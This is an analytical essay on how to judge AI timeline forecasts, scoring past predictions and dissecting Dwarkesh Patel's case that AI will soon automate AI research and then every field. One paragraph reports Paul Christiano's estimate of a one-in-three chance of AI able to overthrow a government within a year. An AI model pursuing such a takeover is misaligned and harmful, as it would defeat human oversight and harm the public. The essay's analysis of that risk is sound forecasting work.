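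Farmer and Lafond's sample is biased toward technologies that improved, because they began with 66 and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement, including nuclear electricity. Someone forecasting in the 1960s wouldn't have known which to drop, so the real error for a new technology is probably larger than their formula implies. The AI drivers that people now extrapolate are selected in a similar way, because people rarely base a timeline on a method that has stopped improving.

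Failed forecasts are more likely to become famous than successful ones. People still joke about the prediction of flying cars, but few remember who predicted that businesses would use computers. Suppose 60 of 100 trend forecasts are right, and people remember one in 20 of the successes and one in five of the failures. They will remember three successes and eight failures, and conclude that trend forecasts fail almost three quarters of the time, when the true figure is 40%.

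Sceptical forecasts have failed too. In October 1903, a *New York Times* editorial suggested that a practical flying machine might take one million to ten million years, and the Wright brothers flew that December. A list of failed dates for fusion is no better evidence against an AI forecast than this editorial is for one. The relevance of an earlier failure depends on whether the AI forecast relies on the same premise that failed.

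Technology forecasts lean towards optimism, but it's unclear how many years to add to correct for this. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts were as likely to be too late as too early, and Mullins reached the same conclusion. But Mullins could calculate an error in years only for the 236 forecasts, out of 423, whose events had happened. Some of the other 187 predicted events that still hadn't happened, so their dates were certainly too early. How optimistic the forecasts were overall depends on how many of those events will ever happen.

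## How recent AI forecasts and bottleneck claims have scored

Recent forecasts have mostly underestimated AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. The general public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they expected within six months took between six and 18 months.

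Todd takes many of these forecasts from a standing panel that he joined in August 2025. Its 339 experts receive precise questions every month (Tetlock and Karger, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Revenue in the table is annualised, meaning the current rate projected over a full year.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% at the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
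| LiveCodeBench Pro score (programming) | Todd: 23% at the end of 2026 | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours at the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion at the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% at the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

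Todd predicted faster progress than most of the panel on both benchmarks, but still greatly underestimated it. His forecast for time horizons was better, and in October it looked on track to reach the six hours he predicted for the end of 2026. His forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading developers by the end of the year may turn out too high.

### Two mistakes about trends

Todd says his forecasts were slow because it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or AI would return to its older pace, and he often forecast something halfway between.

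Forecasts of time horizons depend heavily on this choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success. Doubling every seven months, as in the longer record, would raise that to 2.2 hours by the end of 2026, while doubling every four months would raise it to about 11 hours. The usual forecast of three hours therefore implied an almost complete return to the older trend. Models reached three hours in April 2026, a doubling every 3.9 months. It is still reasonable to forecast a value between the two trends when the newer one has only a year of data, as Todd did in forecasting six hours.

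Todd also got the shape of the curve wrong. At the low end of a benchmark, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, but he had treated it as equal to a rise from 10% to 12%. Scores can't keep doubling past 100%, so it is easier to work with the odds of success, p/(1 − p), which can grow by a constant factor indefinitely.

Even with this correction, a forecast of FrontierMath scores depends heavily on whether the trend line begins just before or just after a single model, OpenAI's o3. The best score in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* rose from 2% in late 2024 to 40.7% at the end of 2025, a 34-fold rise in the odds. Nine more months at that pace gives 91%, close to the 94% that models reached. But o3 had already scored 24% in December 2024, and from that starting point the odds only about doubled during 2025. Nine more months at the slower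 pace gives 55%.

Epoch AI's review also shows that "almost everyone" is too strong. It covers 421 people, many early in AI careers, who answered a survey by the website AI Digest around when o3 appeared. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, which was almost exactly right. They were also nearly right on a benchmark of machine-learning research tasks. Their forecasts were too low on two other benchmarks and too high on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repairs.

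The survey's forecasters underestimated revenue the most. Their median forecast for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The out-of-date starting point supplied in the survey explains only part of the error. With the right starting point, someone who expected revenue to triple would have forecast about $19 billion, but revenue grew 4.8-fold. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue.

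Epoch AI briefly mentions that respondents who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected it later. This is the most useful result for judging timelines. The two groups can agree on next year's benchmark scores and still disagree about how much closer a high score brings that milestone, so we can't yet use accuracy on benchmarks to decide whose dates to trust.

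### The researchers who said 2054

The largest error was in mathematics. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes a 2024 survey of people who had published at leading AI venues. According to Todd, their median forecast for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came in September 2026, less than two years after the survey.

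A median of 2054 doesn't rule out an earlier date. If the chance is the same every year, a 50% chance by 2054 implies about a 4% chance by September 2026. Tetlock and Karger's experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium problem by 2040, which implies about 6% in the first year on the same assumption. Todd's estimate was 7% by the end of 2027. These forecasts all gave an early solution a low probability, so one such solution would be weak evidence against them. The case against the forecasts is stronger because AI had solved hundreds of other open problems by October, though once a model could solve the first few, the rest were not independent surprises.

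Todd says he had expected a wider gap between AI's performance on hard problems with known answers and on problems that need new insight. He doubted that success on the first kind would carry over so well to the second, and in mathematics he was wrong.

Earlier rounds of the survey had a better record. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked the 32 milestones in the 2016 round seven years later and found the experts' overall view of progress "just right". However, other forecasters had already underestimated progress in mathematics. Superforecasters expected models to score about 13% on MATH, a set of contest problems, by June 2022, but models reached 50%, according to Planned Obsolescence. Participants in a forecasting tournament with cash prizes also underestimated progress on benchmarks, according to an analysis published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

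### How AI 2027's authors graded it

*AI 2027* is easier to grade than most forecasts because it attaches numbers and dates to many events on the way to the milestone. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, gave each measured quantity a *pace of progress*. A pace of 1 means that the quantity moved as fast as in the scenario, and 0.5 means half as fast.

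OpenAI's valuation rose at about a third of the predicted pace. It was $300 billion when the scenario appeared in April 2025, and the scenario had the leading company reaching $500 billion that June. OpenAI reached that figure in October, so the rise took six months instead of two. Revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at about $20 billion against $18 billion. Scores on SWE-bench Verified were well behind. The scenario had them rising from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best model got 74.5%.

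In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo put the overall pace at about 65%, but that figure depends on how the results are combined. They preferred to average within each category and then across categories, which gave 58–66%. Treating every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The results differ because averaging by category can give a single prediction in one category as much weight as four predictions in another. If the single prediction has a pace of 30% and the other four each have a pace of 90%, the average is 60% by category and 78% by prediction.

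The score also depends on which version of the forecast is graded. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the group's 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve in its published graph, which contained an error. Readers in 2025 saw the graph, so 0.66 is the fairer score for the public forecast. The 1.04 figure is more relevant to judging the model itself.

As more results came in, Lifland and colleagues raised their estimate to about 75% in July and 70–90% in August. Some of that rise may come from changes to the list of predictions. By August they had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the slow SWE-bench result, and the late-2025 predictions about compute. They had also split one estimate of how much AI speeds up research into separate public and internal figures.

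The scenario's fast take-off begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, it would begin after 32 months, around the end of 2027. At 58% it would begin in April 2028, and at 90% in March 2027, so the choice of grading method moves the date by about a year. These dates assume that progress stays at the same percentage of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo doubted this in February because they expected compute and staff to grow more slowly. By November, the AI-driven speed-up that the group inferred from METR's assessment was ahead of the scenario, so whether progress is slower or faster than predicted depends on the measure.

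The scenario's biggest numerical error was predicting that public attention would rise much faster than the chosen opinion survey showed. The scenario also had China's government merging its companies' AI projects by mid-2026, which didn't happen. The authors graded their own work and could have been generous, but they published the individual predictions and results so others can check them.

### Forecasts that came too early

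Judging AI forecasting by famous quotations leads to the opposite of Todd's conclusion. *2025 in AI predictions* graded dated claims about 2025 and found that most had overestimated AI. Elon Musk said AI would probably be smarter than any single human that year. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said in March that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. One forecaster expected a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, when the best score was 37.2%.

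These findings are compatible with Todd's because the forecasts came from different people. A panel includes members who expect nothing dramatic, while those who volunteer striking predictions about next year mostly expect rapid progress. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) deliberately collects the loudest predictions. Of the five it had settled by August, only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad was right. The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own year-ahead forecasts, has a record between these extremes, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses since 2018.

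One well-known early forecast that missed rested on a single driver, the rapid improvement of neural networks at recognising images. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. The networks kept improving, and software became good at spotting many abnormalities, but hospitals still train and employ radiologists.

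The weak premise was that reading images well would be enough to replace radiologists. Radiologists also choose the right scan, compare it with the patient's history, advise other doctors and take responsibility for the diagnosis. If reading images took 40% of a radiologist's time, software that did all of it instantly would let each radiologist handle about two thirds more patients, but the hospital would still need radiologists. Cheaper scans might also lead doctors to order more of them. A forecast that software would match specialists at finding a particular kind of tumour would have depended on far fewer assumptions than a forecast about the whole profession.

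Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* added up growth in compute and improvements in algorithms to predict AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* rates three of the essay's main predictions as on track in mid-2026, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that openly available models would fade, but they remained competitive even though the compute trend Aschenbrenner relied on continued.

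Counting hits and misses can also hide which forecasts were useful. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. None did, but an AI solved one less than nine months after the year ended, whereas the researchers' median forecast was off by about 28 years.

### Bottleneck claims under the same rules

To score a bottleneck claim in the same way, a grader needs a deadline, a checkable result and a named obstacle. Claims with all three are scarce, and hardly any sceptic has said that progress in general would halt by a particular year. The nearest cases are narrower:

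| Claim | Deadline | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality text will run out (Villalobos and colleagues, 2022) | 2024 | Failed |
| Models will still fail word puzzles that people find easy (Jessica Taylor, 2023) | 2025 | Failed |
| No system will do more than four tasks on an agreed list (Gary Marcus, 2025) | End of 2025 | Held |
| Growth in time horizons will slow as reinforcement learning uses up spare compute (forum post, 2026) | 2027 | Open, no slowdown so far |
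| AI won't make a 2025-quality video game in a month (Taylor Lunt, 2025) | July 2027 | Open |
| Errors doom models that write one token at a time (LeCun) | None | Too vague |

Villalobos and colleagues estimated when text would run short, not when progress would stop. Jessica Taylor's claim was about planning. The original puzzle was to write 20 words in which exactly two words appear twice in a row and exactly two appear three times in a row. Taylor thought models might solve this puzzle by 2025 but would fail at something similar. Taylor later marked the prediction false, citing reasoning models in particular.

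Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, was right about the list, which he and policy researcher Miles Brundage had drawn up for a bet about 2027. This is good evidence that reliability still limited AI at the end of 2025, but a one-year forecast can't show that the limit will last. Marcus did worse on mathematics. In July 2025, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted rapid progress in the field, and Todd reports that Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

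A sceptic can also judge current models correctly for the wrong reason. In 2025, Robert de Neufville wrote that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He suspected they were the wrong tool because they seemed poor at producing new insights. He withdrew that argument in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), citing open mathematics problems that models had since solved.

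The scores support both the original observation and the retraction. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of the ten best bots trailed professional forecasters by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. By the summer of 2026 the gap was 0.26 points, too small to distinguish from zero, though professionals still took the top four individual places.

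Reliability claims are often the hardest to settle. Taylor Lunt also predicted that AI would not "substantially" speed up software projects by the end of 2027. That word is open to dispute, so his video-game prediction is more useful. Gordon Worley gave a 70% chance that developers would fail to learn to steer AI within five years and would therefore be unable to build AGI. His forecast has a date, but a grader would have to decide what counts as steering. Scoring Toby Ord's argument about RLVR compute would require figures that developers keep private.

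Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, complains that some sceptics respond to each achievement by naming another that would really impress them. Writing the test down in advance, as Marcus and Taylor did, prevents this. Optimists need to do the same. Musk, for example, first predicted AI smarter than any single human for 2025, then predicted digital superintelligence for 2025 or, failing that, 2026 "for sure".

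### A short record, mostly of benchmarks

These misses cover only eighteen months, and they are not independent. The same few models raised the scores on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and METR's tasks, and probably helped raise revenue too. Someone who wrongly expected a return to the older trend would have underestimated all four. The four misses are therefore closer to one mistake than to four separate ones, and the pattern could reverse if progress slowed in 2027.

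Benchmarks also favour checkable tasks, where AI has improved fastest. The Remote Labor Index, in which people judge the results, is only a partial exception. AI's effects on the wider economy have been much smaller. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large change in GDP or employment by now.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect this lag to continue. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they argue that AI's benefits and risks arrive when people deploy it, and that many of the limits are outside the AI systems, so AI can't remove them by improving itself. They also think technical progress is easier to predict than its social effects. Their example is a 2021 essay in which Kokotajlo described the years to 2026. They say its predictions about the technology were remarkably accurate, but its predictions about society were mostly wrong even in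 direction, as Kokotajlo conceded.

The missed social predictions in *AI 2027* fit this view, but the revenue figures are harder to reconcile with slow adoption. Companies paid for AI sooner than even optimistic forecasters expected, and workers used it for more of their tasks than most of the panel had predicted. Neither figure measures how much more those companies or workers produced. Tetlock and Karger's experts expect AI to assist in 18% of US work hours by 2030, about four times the share when they answered. Checking that forecast will test adoption more directly than any benchmark.

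The scores so far cover only steps towards the milestones. The forecasts that matter most to planners are of AI that can replace software engineers or the best researchers, and most of these give dates of 2027 or later. An error in the dating premise would not show up in any of the results above.

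## Checking one forecast from start to finish

In November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. He expected it to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Patel relies mainly on one driver, training on checkable tasks. This training has made AI very good at mathematics, and he expects the same for AI research because it resembles the kind of mathematics that AI does well. AIs doing this research would then make so much progress in a single year that AI would soon match experts in every other field. Eleven months earlier, he had looked at the same driver and concluded that AGI was probably a decade or two away.

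### Why Patel changed his mind

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, saw a conflict between expecting AGI soon and being enthusiastic about RLVR. Developers were paying for environments that taught models to use web browsers and build financial models in Excel. He argued that teaching these skills in advance would be unnecessary if models were about to learn on the job as people do, and that AGI wasn't close if they weren't. He thought human-level learning on the job might take another five to ten years.

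Some optimists answered that developers only had to train an AI researcher, and a million copies of it could then work out how to make machines learn. Patel found this "super implausible". People had been looking for an algorithm for general intelligence for most of a century, and he didn't believe a system without a child's ability to learn would find it.

In November he adopted the answer he had rejected. He still thinks that models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less useful at work, but he no longer assumes that AI has to learn like a person before it can do important research.

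The main reason was that by the autumn, models that still learned poorly on the job had solved hundreds of open mathematics problems, including the Navier–Stokes problem and some that had been open for decades. That is a good reason to drop the premise, because in December he had assumed that a narrow system couldn't succeed where people had failed for so long. But mathematicians had stated the Navier–Stokes problem exactly before any AI attempted it, and nobody has yet stated exactly what a general learning algorithm must do.

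He was still sceptical in August, when he debated the question with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Ryan Greenblatt*, his view then was roughly that AI learns a skill only from many checkable examples of that skill, although it can combine the skills it has. The post's author doesn't think even current AI works this way. In a comment accompanying the post, someone asks what checkable examples developers had of everything today's models can do. If models built many of those abilities from simpler ones, it is hard to predict what else they could do by combining skills.

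Patel also cites evidence from inside AI companies. Besides METR's finding that Anthropic's pace had doubled, he notes that the top tenth of OpenAI's researchers by usage increased their spending on coding agents from about $1,000 a day to over $7,000 during the summer. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. These figures show rapid adoption but are weaker evidence of better research, because spending is an input and the 26% depends on what Anthropic counts as leading.

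### The step to AI research

Patel's first conclusion needs these five premises:

- *Regularity*: more training on checkable tasks keeps making models better at well-defined problems.
- *Supply*: developers can keep finding the compute, tasks and checks.
- *Reach*: the skill extends from mathematics to AI research.
- *Sufficiency*: nothing else that research needs, such as compute for experiments, holds it back.
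- *Dating*: AI reaches the level of the best researchers within about two years.

The best evidence that progress is regular is how quickly models have improved at mathematics. Patel's examples run from a model in 2023 that couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers to the Millennium problem in 2026. Patel himself made the best objection in December, when he said people were using the prestige of pretraining's scaling law to support claims about RLVR, which had no well-fitted public trend. His examples don't supply one, because a contest medal and a Millennium problem can't be measured in the same unit. His case rests on how many results arrived and how quickly. A developer could test the premise by fixing a set of open problems, predicting from smaller training runs how many the next model will solve, and publishing the prediction before training it.

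Attempts at problems are plentiful. In *Noam Brown* (2026), Patel calculates that the 130 billion tokens behind the Navier–Stokes work equal about 4,000 years of one person's full-time thinking. Good tasks may be scarcer. Cindy Wu objected that somebody has to define a score before a model can improve it, and that most of the work of building AGI is turning vague goals into measures a model can't game.

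In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers with a study he did with Jerry Han, a Princeton student. They compared datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. The data had improved mainly through filtering and synthetic text, which require expertise only in machine learning, so an AI that does research could presumably make the same kind of improvements.

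This is a good answer for pretraining but a less convincing one for reinforcement learning. Patel's December essay pointed out that developers have spent billions of dollars on doctors and other experts to write questions and reference answers for this kind of training. A direct test would be to train one model on expert-written tasks in a field and another on AI-written tasks, then have experts in that field grade both models' work without knowing which model produced it.

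Patel's argument for reach is more original. Mathematicians mostly want to understand mathematics, so they value a new concept, such as that of a group, far more than the answer to one more puzzle. AI companies want a recipe that makes training cheaper or a model smarter, and they can use it without knowing why it works. A system that can answer thousands of well-defined questions but invents no new theory should therefore be worth more to an AI company than to a mathematics department.

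Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks much of AI research consists of persistence and connecting known ideas. His example is the transformer, published in 2017. He believes people could have invented it two years earlier because they already had its main parts, including *attention*, a way for a model to draw on distant parts of a text. The example gives his view some support, but Douglas knows in hindsight which ideas to connect. A researcher in 2015 would have needed experiments or good judgement to find the right combination among many others, most of them useless.

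The best objection is that some research has no target to optimise. Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the company Baseten, made this point in September, in the discussion published as Patel's *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Zhang (张) reports in *我们距离RSI还有多远？* that O'Neill's example was the first GPT model. While DeepMind was trying to reach intelligence through games, Alec Radford chose to predict the next token across large amounts of text. A program can easily measure how well a model predicts the next token, but someone first had to decide that this was the right thing to measure.

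Lambert (2026) makes a similar distinction in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*. He expects models to be superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to run large groups of chips, which will make experiments much easier, but he doesn't expect this to make the models themselves dramatically different. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that even in mathematics, people were still setting the agenda and supplying the initial strategies in late November.

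Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium problem without being able to ask deep questions. He also lists measures of general progress that don't depend on any particular method, such as a model's error on text it hasn't seen, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether it could work out general relativity from text written before 1700.

These would make good tests, but they differ greatly in how well they can guide daily research. Every small experiment measures a model's error on unseen text, whereas the relativity test requires training a new model on old text alone for each new method. Patel's argument is therefore stronger for AI that improves today's methods than for AI that replaces them, and the best human researchers do both. To test whether AI can match them, a developer could give AI and a leading human team equal compute for six months, let each choose its own directions,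 and then train one model with each side's methods.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* lists two common objections to the claim that a single driver is sufficient: new algorithms may get harder to find, and finding them may take compute that AI labour can't replace. Patel thinks AI research still has plenty of easy gains for a persistent system, which answers only the first objection. The acceleration at Anthropic suggests that neither problem has stopped progress so far, though Anthropic's compute was also growing.

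A related worry is that some methods help much only in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a method that makes a run of 10^20 operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10^25 four times as efficient. If past efficiency gains came partly from growing runs, progress would slow once compute stopped growing.

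Davidson thinks the effect is small because companies probably measure algorithmic progress every few months, and training runs grow only a little in that time. On his figures, if training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and the benefit rises steadily with scale, three months of growth makes the same method only about 4% more useful. He asks companies to publish the data that would settle this. They could also give identical teams of AI researchers different amounts of compute. If a team with a tenth of the compute made nearly as much progress, the compute objection would be hard to defend.

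The date is the weakest part of the forecast, because it depends on how one extrapolates Anthropic's figures. If the odds that Claude leads a piece of work keep growing as they did between February and August, the share it leads passes 90% in early 2027. If the share rises in a straight line, it gets there in late 2027. Patel may need a different date, because Claude could lead 90% of the work while people still made the choices that matter most. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of an AI that can take over AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. A forecaster could make such a date testable by saying in advance what would count as reaching the milestone, such as a company letting AI choose all its experiments for three months and progressing at least as fast as before.

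### The step to every field

AI could match the best AI researchers and still be a mediocre lawyer. Patel expects otherwise, mainly because learning algorithms are general. Researchers invented the transformer to improve translation, and it turned out to be good at writing text and generating images. Developers first debugged reasoning models on school mathematics and simple code, and those models are now useful in many other fields.

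*Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* presents the opposite case as plausible, in which AI could be vastly better than people at mathematics and other formal fields for several years around 2030 but worse than them at most office jobs. But it leaves out any feedback from AI doing AI research, so it challenges the idea of spillover from mathematics more than it challenges Patel's full argument.

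A harder objection comes from Patel's December essay. A biologist told him that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher who was present said it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel argues that a person can learn such a task from a few words of explanation, but that training a model for each one would never be worth it, because each laboratory prepares its slides differently and most jobs contain hundreds of these small tasks.

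In his November reply, he accepts that AI is still narrow, since GPT-6 can solve Millennium problems but can't do his video editor's job. But GPT-6 is better than GPT-3 at nearly everything, and he expects AI researchers to make as much progress in one year as there was from GPT-3 to GPT-6. The result would be systems that are general in the way people are.

That progress took about six years, so the forecast requires roughly a sixfold speed-up, compared with the doubling METR found. Training compute also grew during those years. At 4.5-fold a year, it grows about 8,300-fold in six years but only 4.5-fold in one. Better software would have to make up for the missing 1,800-fold or so, as well as repeat six years of software progress in one year. It might, but the doubled pace is not yet evidence that it can. If progress instead held steady at three times the old rate from the end of 2028,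 the same amount would take two years and finish at the end of 2030, just after Patel's date.

Paul Christiano, head of the Alignment Research Center, thinks even less contact with the world might be enough. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he argues that people would have very little chance of competing with some systems trained entirely inside a data centre. He gives a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. Such a system wouldn't have to match the best expert in every field, so his argument supports a less demanding milestone than Patel's.

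Developers could test this step by leaving a whole occupation out of training, building no environments for it and hiring no one from it to write tasks. If each new model did that job better after a few days of ordinary instruction, general ability would be extending to work the models hadn't been trained for. If new models improved only at the occupations developers had trained them for, Patel's December view would still be right.

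In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), Williams separates the direction of progress in each such claim from its speed. This distinction is useful here because even in December, Patel thought AI would eventually learn as people do. A reader can accept that AI researchers will probably produce broadly capable systems and still think they are unlikely to do so by 2030.

### Combining the judgements

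If five premises each have an 80% chance, the chance that all five hold is 33%, but only if each 80% assumes that the earlier premises have held. People often estimate each premise separately. Suppose there is an even chance that AI research is easy for AI to automate. If it is, each premise has a 95% chance, and if it isn't, each has a 65% chance. Each premise considered alone then has an 80% chance, but the chance that all five hold is 44%. Once four have held, it is more likely that AI research is easy to automate, so the chance of the fifth rises to 90%.

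The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the general mistake the *multiple-stage fallacy*. His example is a 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him about a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to about 2%. But a candidate who had survived five stages would be much stronger than Trump looked in 2015, so the chance of passing the sixth should have been well above 50%. Trump's win doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, but a sceptic can use this method to make any forecast look unlikely by dividing it up further. For example, ten premises at 80% each multiply to 11%. Multiplying also ignores other routes to the milestone, such as a method that has little to do with checkable tasks.

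Multiplication can also give too high a figure, because an argument may depend on an assumption that nobody listed. Patel's dates assume that governments and companies don't deliberately slow AI development, but leaders of several AI companies asked for a slowdown in 2026. Some forecasters state this assumption as a condition, so a planner has to estimate the chance of a slowdown separately.

A simple formula puts these corrections together:

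P = s(1 − u) + [1 − s(1 − u)]·r

P is the chance that the milestone arrives by the date, and s is the chance that all the listed premises hold. If they do, u is the chance that something unlisted still defeats the argument. If the argument fails, r is the chance that the milestone arrives on time by another route. With s at 44%, u at 15% and r at 20%, P is 50%.

If that 50% is the chance that AI matches the best researchers in time, and the step from there to every field by 2030 also has a 50% chance, the chance of both is 25%. If AI could still reach every field by 2030 in 5% of the cases where the first step failed, the total chance of reaching every field by then would be about 28%. These inputs are invented, but they show how someone can take the first half of Patel's forecast very seriously and still consider the second half unlikely.

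### Bottlenecks nobody has named

Patel observed in December that developers keep removing what people had considered the last obstacle to AGI. Models acquired general understanding, then the ability to learn from a few examples, then reasoning, but each time they still couldn't do most office work. He expected this pattern to continue. Three AI researchers were asked in September what they would blame if no intelligence explosion had happened by 2036. Zhang reports that Beren Millidge chose a gap between benchmarks and the real world, John Schulman chose poor judgement, and O'Neill suspected that AI would need a new design which today's AI couldn't invent.

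Laplace's rule of succession gives a rough probability from such a record by adding one imaginary case of each outcome to the observed ones. After three disappointments out of three, the chance of another is therefore 4/5, or 80%. But a new obstacle matters to a forecast only if overcoming it takes longer than the forecast allows. If the chance of that is one half, u should be 40%. In the example above, this lowers P from 50% to 41%.

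That allowance is probably too large for AI research alone, since Patel's record concerns office work in general, but it is more suitable for the step to every field. Surprises have also sped up progress. Cotra's model did not include the reasoning methods that later became a major driver, so a forecaster who allows for unknown bottlenecks should also allow for unknown drivers by raising r. Forecasters who have already lowered their estimate for the sufficiency premise because of unknown obstacles shouldn't deduct for them again.

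A forecaster who extrapolates a driver has to explain how it works, how much it contributes and when it will be enough. A sceptic who names a bottleneck should likewise explain how it would slow progress, by how much and when, and say what evidence would refute the claim.

In July 2025, Willison (2025) quoted the mathematician Daniel Litt's list of what might keep AI from doing high-quality mathematics on its own. It included long context, long-term planning, consistency, unclear rewards and a lack of training data. Litt said some of these might soon be solved. He also thought an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was obviously not "clearly on the horizon", but one appeared 16 months later. The list was sensible, but it had no estimates of how large each obstacle was or when it might be overcome, so a forecaster couldn't have used it to choose between 2026 and 2046.

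Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* has a clearer mechanism. As a company adds compute and AI agents, more of their work gets lost or repeated, so progress should look more like a straight line than an exponential. To become a forecast, the claim needs a number for how much is lost. For example, someone could predict that until the end of 2028, ten times as many agents will produce less than twice as many useful discoveries. That prediction would be wrong if a company made five times as many discoveries with ten times as many agents.

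### Questions to ask, in order

The order matters because a vague milestone makes the later questions impossible to answer.

1. What exactly is supposed to happen, by when, and how would people who disagree know that it had?
2. Which driver supports the date, and how much support is left without it?
3. Has anyone used the driver's past effect to predict new results in advance, and how far beyond the old data?
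4. What has to keep growing until the date, and who will pay for it?
5. Have the gains appeared in work like the milestone's, judged by people who need that work?
6. What else does the milestone need? For each proposed bottleneck, what are the mechanism, size, date and refuting sign?
7. Why does this particular level of the measured quantity mark the milestone, and how far does the date move if the level is wrong?
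8. If the forecast has several steps, how likely is each one once the earlier ones have happened?
9. How much should other routes raise the total, and how much should unnamed obstacles lower it?
10. What could happen in the next year that would move the date earlier, and what would move it later?
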